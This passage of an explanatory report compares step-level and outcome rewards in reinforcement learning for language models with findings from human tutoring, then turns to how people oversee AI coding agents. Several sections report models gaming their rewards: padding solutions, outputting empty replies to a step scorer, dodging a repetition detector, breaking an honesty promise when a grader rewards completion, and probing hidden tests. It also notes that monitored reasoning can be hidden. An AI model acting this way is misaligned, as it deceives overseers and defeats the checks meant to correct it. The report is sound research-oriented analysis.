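| Five steps, one of them wrong (0.1) | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| The same with five empty steps added | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

When step scores are summed, a padded solution with a serious error scores higher than a short, entirely correct one. Averaging removes the direct reward for padding, but a model can still pad to dilute a mistake. The product penalizes length, and only the minimum is unaffected by the empty steps.

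Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues saw this kind of padding in 2024, when models they trained with step scores learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes the same weakness as a structural bias, in which a few high-scoring steps make up for wrong ones.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a training run. The model had to rotate one complex number around another. It wrote three steps describing its plan, then six steps of working that went wrong partway through. The reward model correctly scored the bad steps below zero. But with summed credit, the three introductory steps received +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six steps of working received negative credit. The update therefore made the model more likely to announce a plan and less likely to carry it out.

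As a result, the 7-billion-parameter model began to collapse after 25 training updates. By update 80, its average score on five maths tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

### Scoring an attempt by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with something very close to the minimum. If *rᵢ* is the score of step *i*, they multiply it by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

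*wᵢ* = exp(−*rᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*rⱼ* / *T*)

Training used *T* = 0.1, so with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The training software can add up the weighted scores as usual, but the total stays close to the worst step's score. In the rotation example, every step now received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the largest penalty.

| Reward for the 7-billion-parameter maths model | Average on five tests |
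|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, weighted toward the minimum | 49.3% |
| Weighted step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on step scores alone did about as well as training on final answers and took roughly 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Training on both did best, but 4.5 points of its five-point lead over final-answer training came from one contest with 40 problems, of which the model solved 33 after combined training and 24 after final-answer training. Combined training also did best on two other models, beating final-answer training by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

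Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not end it. At around update 270, the model trained only on step scores began to give replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step from the text so far, so it gave these replies high marks even though no solution followed. Such a short reply also has no weak step to lower its minimum. The survey's claim that this method prevents the model from exploiting such patterns is therefore too strong.

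Small choices elsewhere in the training method created other loopholes. In one version, the formula for comparing attempts penalised those with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps.

Answer checks can fail too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, the model eventually produced long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer. The answer checker passed them, the reward model didn't penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to repetitive solutions, but the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed. Baker and colleagues had feared that students would evade detection in a similar way.

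### Paying for progress

Rewarding steps by how much they change the chance of success, as in the credit formula described earlier, removes the incentive to pad a solution with empty steps. If five useful steps raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.9, they receive 0.5 credit in total, and five empty steps added afterward receive none because the chance stays at 0.9.

A reward for progress has to fall when the chance of success falls, or a model can earn it repeatedly by going back and forth. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998 with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The program earned a reward for riding toward a goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The following year, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward equal to the change in some measure of progress, a method called potential-based shaping, doesn't alter which strategy is best.

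As described earlier, Setlur and colleagues also rewarded steps for progress. But this remedy needs good estimates of the chance of success. If a trained predictor supplies them, a model may learn to write sentences that raise the predictor's estimates without making success more likely.

Suppose an empty but confident sentence raises the predicted chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, but the final answer is wrong. The sentence earns +0.4 and the final segment −0.9. If the training software credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, the sentence gets −0.5, so the model isn't rewarded for writing it. If the software credits each step only with its own reward, the sentence gets +0.4, and the model learns to write more sentences like it. Developers can avoid this by estimating the chance of success from sampled continuations instead, because confident filler doesn't make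 those succeed.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues' method, *VeriGate*, uses step scores only when all of the model's attempts at a problem have failed. This limits how often the model can exploit a flawed checker.

Results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show how much the gate contributed. The model averaged 24.8% across six maths tests when trained with GRPO on outcome rewards alone.

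| Use of step scores | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Credited to individual steps | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Both versions did better with the gate than outcome rewards alone, and worse without it. The gate added almost 17 points for the cruder version and six for the version that gave credit to individual steps.

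To test whether models were learning to reason or just to score well with their reward model, Agrawal and colleagues scored the same solutions with a second reward model, Math-Shepherd. The model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 with the reward model from its training but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. The *VeriGate* model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first model's large drop is good evidence that it had learned the quirks of its own reward model. The evidence that the *VeriGate* model reasoned better is weaker, because both models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in this comparison and Math-Shepherd is a fairly weak judge.

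The method also compares each step's credit with the group average, so the model gains nothing from a trick that raises all of these credits by the same amount. Agrawal and colleagues prove this, but padding isn't such a trick, because their method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. If one attempt has five steps scored at 0.9 and another has the same steps plus five empty ones, their formula gives the first step an advantage of about +0.1 in the short attempt and +1.9 in the padded one.

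So only the gate can protect against padding, and it fails to do so on the hardest problems, where no attempt succeeds and the model can keep collecting step scores indefinitely. Agrawal and colleagues also found that the reward model's scores matched the correctness of answers reasonably well on ordinary problems but much less well on hard ones. The gate therefore uses the step checker where it is least reliable, though the improved test scores suggest that even poor guidance was better than none.

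### Models that learn what the grader wants

A padded solution exploits a weakness in one checker. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Such a model would be hard to recognise, because it would behave exactly as intended whenever the grader rewarded the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about their graders. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version's documents, graders preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other version's documents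 reversed these preferences.

A model that cares what users want should write code that follows the users' supposed preference in both versions, while a model that follows the grader's preference in both is seeking reward. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a model that read them in a prompt might recognise a test and change its answer to suit. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

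Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more often as its training went on. In a test with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
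| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in each case, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late copy's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues think training favours this because finding out what the grader rewards works in many environments, while a trick such as padding works only in some.

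Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. When they reversed the grader's supposed preference, the cheating-trained model's behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The o3 results are for copies without safety training. The study also covered a limited set of tasks and did not compare step rewards with outcome rewards, so it can't show that finer feedback makes reward-seeking worse. It does suggest that a model with a perfect record on a step checker may only have learned what the checker tests for.

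Models have also used something like students' guess-and-check tactic. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the research organisation METR. The model used feedback on its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests, much as a student tries one box after another to find the answers. Watching a model's reasoning for signs of such plans can help, but penalising the plans it reveals can lead the model to hide them.

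### Performance goals and reward-seeking

The obvious human counterpart to a reward-seeking model is a student with performance goals, who cares more about doing well than about learning. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2004 that such goals might explain gaming. In the study of 102 students, they included a question on whether a student would rather have problems that were easy to get right or problems that taught a lot, "even if I won't look so smart".

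The correlation between performance goals and harmful gaming was 0.00. Students with performance goals worked more slowly than other students, made slightly fewer errors per step, and learned about as much. Baker and colleagues suggest that these students may have been trying to do well on each step rather than rushing to finish more problems.

The finding rests on only two questions, but it fits the o3 results better than it first appears to. A student who wants good marks on every step has reason to work carefully if careful work is the easiest way to get them. Similarly, a reward-seeking model behaves well while its grader rewards good behaviour. In both cases, behaviour would reveal the goal only when the checks were faulty or absent. The tutoring studies did not test this, although Baker recalls that when a teacher told a student to stop gaming, the student usually started again as soon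 as the teacher walked away.

### Students have reasons, while training selects what scores

Some students game the tutor because they dislike it or are frustrated by a step they can't do. A clearer explanation or a word of encouragement might persuade them to stop. Most students don't game much, even though the tactics are easy to discover and would save them work. They may want to learn, or be embarrassed to be seen clicking through hints.

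If padding turns up by chance in a model's solutions and scores well, the update makes it more common, so a model can learn to pad without any motive. Suppose a model pads 1% of its solutions, and padded ones score 9.0 while the others score 4.5. After ten of the simplified updates described earlier, it pads 5% of them, and after 14 it pads 73%. Real training uses much smaller updates and other safeguards, but the sudden failures that Cheng and colleagues saw followed a similar pattern. A trick can stay too rare to notice for most of a run and then become common within a few updates.

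Gaming a step also harms students and models differently. A student who does it mainly misses a chance to learn from that step, and may still learn from the next one. In reinforcement learning, a high score for a trick directly trains the model to repeat it, so the trick can become the main thing the model learns.

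## Changing the amount of step support as the learner improves

A beginner solving 3x + 2 = 20 may need a separate box for each line of working and a hint about subtracting 2 from both sides. After thirty problems like this, the boxes only make the student type out steps they could do in their head. Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called this problem the assistance dilemma. Help saves a student from floundering, but it also takes away work the student could have learned from. They argued that neither giving nor withholding help is best in general, and that no theory was precise enough for a designer to work out how much help a particular student needs.

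The best amount of step support depends heavily on what the learner already knows. In a 2001 experiment by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues, trade apprentices who were new to a topic learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, but this reversed as they gained experience. Kalyuga's group later called this the expertise reversal effect. They attribute it to the attention experts must use to read the guidance and match it to what they already know. The Why2 physics experiments fit this pattern, since dialogue helped only the students who found the written lessons too advanced.

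As learners improve, tutors usually fade their support, which means withdrawing it gradually. A tutor can remove the boxes for entering steps, give vaguer hints, or ask for a step that it used to supply. Removing a box also makes the feedback coarser, because the tutor can't mark a line that the student doesn't enter. A tutor that fades all its steps becomes an answer-based tutor.

### Three versions of an algebra tutor

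*Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?* (Reddig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared fading with two alternatives among adults taking College Algebra at a technical college in Georgia. Using the tutor was optional. In earlier focus groups, students had said they were overwhelmed by the long lists of steps, which could mean 10 to 20 boxes for a factoring problem.

The researchers randomly assigned each student who opened the tutor to one of three versions for the semester:

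- **All steps.** The student saw every box and had to fill in all of them.
- **Fading steps.** The student started with every box, and the later ones disappeared as the tutor's estimate of mastery rose. At 25% mastery the student saw the first 75% of the steps, and at 75% mastery the first 25%. The student could bring steps back.
- **Steps on request.** The student saw only a box for the final answer. A button added the steps one at a time, starting with the first, and the student then had to complete any step they had added.

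Of the 386 students in nine sections, 110 used the tutor.

| | All steps | Fading steps | Steps on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average course grade | 65% | 76% | 79% |
| Chance of finishing a problem once started | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Extra problems completed, compared with all steps | – | 68 | 239 |

After adjustment for differences between sections, the on-request group finished 9.8 percentage points above the all-steps group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 18.0). The fading group finished 7.6 points above the all-steps group, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The on-request and fading groups differed by only about two points, so the study doesn't show that letting students choose works better than fading.

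The fading version was also at a disadvantage because its first problem looked exactly like the all-steps version, so it made no difference for students who left as soon as they saw that problem. It always removed the later steps first and used the student's average mastery across all the skills in a problem, so a student could keep a box for a skill they had mastered and lose one they still needed.

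Extra practice is a plausible explanation for the on-request group's higher grades, but the study doesn't establish how much it contributed. The researchers estimate that students in that group completed about 290 problems each, compared with about 50 in the all-steps group. They attribute only 28% of the grade advantage to the extra problems, and the uncertainty on that share ranges from zero to more than 100%. They also didn't control how many problems students did, so a motivated student might do more problems and earn better grades without one causing the other.

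The format of the course exams may explain some of the rest. Students had to answer without a list of steps to fill in, as they did from the start in the on-request version. Borchers and colleagues found a similar advantage for students tested in the format they had practised in.

Reddig and colleagues also report that students with flexible support made fewer errors in the tutor, but this is weak evidence of learning. They counted a problem as error-free only if every entry was right, so problems with more boxes were harder to complete without error. A student who fills in each box correctly 95% of the time would complete a 15-box problem without error only 46% of the time. The on-request group was also already ahead on the first problem, before the tutor could have taught much.

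The study has other limits. One instructor taught all nine sections, and fewer than a third of the students chose to use the tutor. So many students gave up on the all-steps version that it's unclear how well it teaches those who stay with it. The paper doesn't report how many steps the on-request students opened, so they may have received anything from answer feedback alone to nearly full step support. The three groups add up to 109 students, but the grade analysis lists 115 observations.

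Still, in this randomised comparison, coarser feedback by default led to better grades. Much of the advantage may come from students not quitting, which has no counterpart in AI training because a model can't abandon a tedious exercise. Another known weakness of leaving the choice to learners is that some click through the hints.

### When to ask and when to tell

A tutor can also change where it gives support without changing the total amount. Cordillera, the dialogue tutor, does this by choosing which steps to ask for and which to supply. Learned rules for that choice beat random choice (*d* = 0.84), though the two groups took part at different times.

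Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010), in *The More the Merrier?*, made a more controlled comparison. They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

gain = (posttest − pretest) / (1 − pretest)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, because the score rose by half of the 60 points available. From records of earlier students, the researchers derived one set of rules to make this gain as large as possible and another to make it as small as possible. They then randomly assigned each new student to one of the two sets, and 57 students finished.

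In both versions, the tutor asked students for about 76% of the steps, and both groups spent a little over four hours with it. But students taught with the helpful rules scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on the posttest, after adjustment for the pretest. With those rules, the tutor asked more often about four of the eight physics principles and less often about the other four, so the totals matched. The average granularity of the dialogue was therefore the same, and the difference in scores came from which steps students had to produce themselves.

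The 0.86 overstates the gain a designer could expect, because the comparison group had deliberately unhelpful rules. Chi and colleagues also say that an earlier attempt to learn such rules had worked poorly, for reasons they didn't fully understand.

It is also unclear how far the rules adapted to the student. The rules for kinetic energy depended on how difficult the step was, how densely the tutor had been using physics terms, and how long the tutor's turns were. The tutor supplied the step in only one of the eight combinations, when the step was easy, the language dense and the turns short. None of these factors measures what the student knows, so the rules may have found good moments to ask without tracking the student's progress.

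### Students who lost their AI tutor

A student who depends on support may do worse when it is removed than one who never had it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with or without an AI tutor, and then everyone took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

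The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. One group had only their textbook and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, whose prompt included the correct solution, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but not the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
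| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% in relative terms but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores roughly unchanged. As in the school experiment by Borchers and colleagues, high practice scores were a poor indicator of what students could do alone.

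The researchers think GPT Base more likely did harm because students used it as a "crutch", asking for solutions they should have worked out, than because it taught them its own mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, they found that problems on which it made more errors of logic did not lead to clearly worse exam results. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

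The two AI tutors differed in accuracy as well as in whether they withheld answers, so we can't tell from the experiment which safeguard mattered more. Support was also removed all at once, so the experiment shows that removing help can expose a lack of learning, but not whether gradually fading the help would have prevented that lack.

### How much help a model needs

A model in training can depend on help much as a student can. The help, which developers call a training-time scaffold, is text added to the prompt during reinforcement learning, such as a strategy, a hint or the first part of a solution. Developers remove it before testing the model.

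Scaffolds can help because a method like GRPO learns from a problem only when some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose the model makes *G* independent attempts at a problem, each with probability *p* of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, and all succeed with probability *p*^*G*. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

With eight attempts, this gives:

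| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A hint that raises the model's chance of success from 1% to 30% makes the problem useful about twelve times as often, because many more groups contain both successes and failures. A hint that raises it to 99% gains nothing, because almost every group then succeeds completely. This is a version of the assistance dilemma with a known optimum at 50%. Any success rate between 30% and 70% produces a mixed group at least 94% of the time, so the hint doesn't have to hit 50% exactly. But the support has to shrink as the model improves, because a hint that once brought it to 50% will eventually bring it close to 100%.

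The formula leaves out whether the model learns anything it can use without the hint. For 2 + 3x = 20, a hint might be that the answer is either 4 or 6. A model that guesses would succeed half the time, and 99% of groups would be mixed, but the updates might teach it only to pick 6. A hint to deal with the multiplication first would be better, because the model could apply it to other equations.

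### A teacher model that writes and withdraws hints

Until recently, people wrote most of these scaffolds in advance or set fixed rules for changing them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, gave the job to a second model. The model in training is the student, and the teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which doesn't change during the run. After every ten training updates, the teacher revises the scaffolds in four stages:

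1. **Diagnosis.** The teacher looks up success rates with and without the current scaffold, reads individual attempts, compares successes with failures on the same task, and checks its last three decisions. It can make up to 15 such queries.
2. **Writing.** It drafts a strategy for a whole class of tasks, or adjusts the hint for a single task. It also sets how often the student will see each strategy.
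3. **Testing.** The current student tries a set of reserved tasks with no strategy, with the old one and with the new one. The teacher uses the three success rates to keep, combine or drop the strategies.
4. **Use.** The student trains with the revised scaffolds for the next ten updates.

The student sees a class strategy in at most about half of its groups, so it also practises without one. The teacher is instructed to start withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it.

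One update on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, shows how this works. On tasks that involved moving two objects, the student would place the first, then pick it up again or never look for the second, so the teacher wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second. On heating tasks, the student already had a strategy but kept reheating the object after putting it down, so the teacher rewrote the strategy to say to place the object once and stop. On cleaning tasks, where the student was already doing well, the teacher kept the text but showed it less often.

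The teacher began with complete procedures, removed most of them after about 50 updates, and later added short reminders about the remaining errors. Support rose again for the two-object tasks, which were still difficult. In mathematics, where the hint was the opening part of a written solution, the average share shown rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 updates and then fell to 26.7%.

The students took every final test without scaffolds:

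| Task | Without scaffolds | *AutoScaffold* |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks completed | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Questions answered using search | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Maths, 4-billion-parameter model | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Maths, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Working code for graphics chips, average of three levels | 47% | 50% |

The gains in maths are small, and most of the figures for training without scaffolds come from other papers, so the runs may also differ in other ways. But the gain on household tasks may be larger than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues give the six types of task equal weight in their own score, and on that basis the comparison model would have scored 84.6%, not 86.7%.

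They also trained versions of *AutoScaffold* with one part changed, again on the household tasks:

| Version | Success without scaffolds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% |
| Scaffolds revised every 20 updates | 90.4% |
| Scaffolds revised every 5 updates | 90.1% |
| No scaffolds | 86.7% |
| Class strategies shown in every group | 86.0% |
| Teacher reads a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| No testing of new strategies | 79.8% |
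| One fixed set of strategies throughout | 78.6% |

The fixed strategies did clearly worse than no help. This resembles expertise reversal, but the strategies came from a different project and were not written for this student, so they may have been unsuitable from the start. The result for showing strategies in every group is inconclusive because it falls between 84.6% and 86.7%.

A cleaner experiment isolated the effect of revising the scaffold. At several points in training, the researchers made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more updates, one with the revised scaffold, one with the previous scaffold and one with none. The copy with the revised scaffold did best every time. This is good evidence that matching support to the current student matters, at least over short periods and on these tasks.

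The large drop without testing shows that relying on the teacher's judgment is risky. Even a strong model that had read the student's failures wrote strategies that did harm when nobody checked them. Unlike a human tutor's bad hint, which affects one student on one problem, a bad strategy affects every task of its type for ten updates.

### Hints the model writes for itself

A model in training can write its own hints instead of getting them from a stronger model, as Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, SAGE, the model first tries a problem unaided. If every attempt fails, it reads a reference solution, condenses it into a short plan, and tries again with the plan in its prompt. If those attempts also fail, it writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level of detail. The model gets hints only on problems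 it has just failed, so its use of hints fell during training without a preset schedule.

They compared SAGE with ordinary GRPO and with Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method that also adds hints after failures but takes them from a stronger model, in this case GPT-5.2. The figures are averages over six maths tests, and *AutoScaffold* used the last of the three models:

| Model | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO | SAGE | *AutoScaffold* |
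|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 21.9% | 21.5% | 23.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.3% | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 68.7% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.1% |

Hints from a much stronger model did no better than no hints. Liao and colleagues suggest that the hints revealed too much, since models trained with Scaf-GRPO explored less. On a separate set of very hard problems, fresh hints from the model itself also beat a fixed set it had written before training. This is possibly because a model's own summary leaves out what it can already do and keeps what it finds difficult, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

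SAGE helped the weakest model most. With GRPO, Llama failed every attempt at 40% of its training problems, so it learned nothing from them. SAGE cut this to 30%. For Qwen3 the figure was about 1% with either method. Because of the extra attempts, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. A faster version, which chose the level of hint from results in the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and was 0.4 to 1.1 points less accurate than full SAGE.

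*AutoScaffold* and SAGE performed equally well on maths, so the elaborate diagnosis had no measurable benefit there. It may matter more for household tasks, where there is no reference solution to condense and failures fall into recognisable types.

Problems that are too easy also waste attempts. In *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems with images, such as geometry diagrams, and had a teacher model rewrite the less useful ones, which were too easy or too hard. They measured usefulness as a weighted average of the rewards, with more weight on the higher ones, minus the ordinary average. This score is zero when every attempt gets the same reward and positive when the rewards differ. The teacher rewrote problems that scored zero or less, which for right-or-wrong rewards are the problems where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Accuracy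 on new problems from the training sources was three to five points higher than with GRPO. The teacher could see the correct answers, as in *AutoScaffold*, so neither method shows how to write good hints for a problem that nobody has solved.

### Why hints are not finer rewards

SAGE and *AutoScaffold* used hints to change what the model did during an attempt. They didn't change the reward, which affects what the model learns from the attempt afterwards. The hints made success more common but gave the training software no information about which step deserved the credit.

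These hints also differ from a tutor's, which address the step where the student is stuck. *AutoScaffold* bases its advice on failures from the previous ten updates, puts it in the prompt, and gives no more help during the attempt. It works more like a teacher who marks homework and then writes advice on the board for the next lesson.

The experiments are therefore evidence about the amount and timing of help, since the granularity of the reward stayed constant. They show that a model trained mainly on outcomes can learn more when its prompts include temporary guidance. They don't show whether step rewards would improve learning further, or whether developers should phase them out as a model improves.

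*VeriGate* comes closest to fading a step reward, because fewer problems trigger its step scores as the model improves. But its gate also limits the damage from a faulty step checker, and the experiments can't separate that benefit from any benefit of fading. A direct test would train one model with a constant share of step reward, a second with a share that shrinks on a fixed schedule, and a third on outcomes alone, then compare how well all three perform without step checks.

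## People reviewing an AI agent's work step by step

A process reward model can score millions of steps during training, but a person supervising an agent can read only a small fraction of that number. Checking every command or mouse click can take longer than doing the task by hand. The right level of detail for feedback therefore depends on how well people spot mistakes and how long they can stay attentive.

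### What human tutors notice and what they miss

VanLehn wrote *What Do Human Tutors Do?* for a forum on people teaching robots and software agents, and on machines teaching people. In the studies he reviews, tutors monitor students by comparing their work with what the tutors would have done themselves. They spot the differences accurately and respond to almost every error that the student doesn't catch.

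Tutors are much worse at finding out why a student made an error than at spotting it. They usually know which ideas the student hasn't mastered, but they rarely know what the student falsely believes or ask questions that would reveal it. If a student turns 2 + 3x into 5x, a tutor will see the mistake and explain the order of operations again, probably without asking what the student thought the rule was.

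VanLehn cites research by Sleeman and colleagues (1989) in which tutors who received detailed information about their students' misconceptions taught much as before, and no more effectively. Telling tutors which correct ideas a student still lacked did make them more effective. For most students, teaching the correct method again seems to be enough.

VanLehn concludes that a machine can rely on people to point out its errors but not to find their causes. It should work out a fix by inventing its own test cases or probing questions. It should also be able to say exactly what it doesn't understand, because tutors often ask "Do you understand?" and weak students tend to say yes.

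This advice suits a novice machine with an expert teacher better than it suits a highly capable agent, since all the tutors in VanLehn's review were experts in their subjects. An agent that knows more than its reviewer will often take steps the reviewer would not have taken, and the reviewer can't tell whether these are mistakes or improvements. The reviewer may also miss a wrong step that resembles their own approach. Having the machine test itself, as VanLehn suggests, depends less on the reviewer's knowledge, but somebody still has to judge whether the tests are any good.

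### Approving every action

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

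A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because 97% of the commands may have been fine. And people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Anthropic commissioned an experiment that gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

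An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those that people caught. Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to promote, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Real stakes would probably make people more careful, but the effect would have to be very large to turn a 13.6% catch rate into reliable protection.

Many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

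Habits also change with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki, and users interrupted about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual actions but step in more often when something looks wrong. However, people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who stop early, and the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

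Watching an agent takes effort too. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning agents displayed because there was too much of it. One said that following it closely made him "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

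### Reviewing only the result

The alternative that takes the least attention is to let the agent finish and then check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

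Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though repairs presumably took some of the extra time.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. Many participants ran checks, but the checks were too general to expose the defect, or the participants misread the evidence when a check did expose it. Tutors have a similar weakness when they notice that an answer is wrong but don't ask the question that would reveal why.

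Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These groups are small, and when Dissanayake and colleagues combined all the tasks, detection was about 40% both before and after a visible failure. But if the pattern is real, it is a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because such an agent produces long runs of correct work.

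Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the code afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but in the Python tasks, code with silent defects also passed its tests.

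### Reviewing the steps or the plan

The benefit of showing people an agent's steps depends on what they see. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge a web-searching agent's answers. Participants saw each answer with a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written justification with links to evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

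| Summary shown | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Justification with evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price without showing that it read the wrong price.

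An earlier study by the same team had an example of this. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record of steps, and tested it on 12 new people with balanced tasks. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

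Approving a plan before the agent starts takes less effort than following its steps. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stepping in once a problem appeared.

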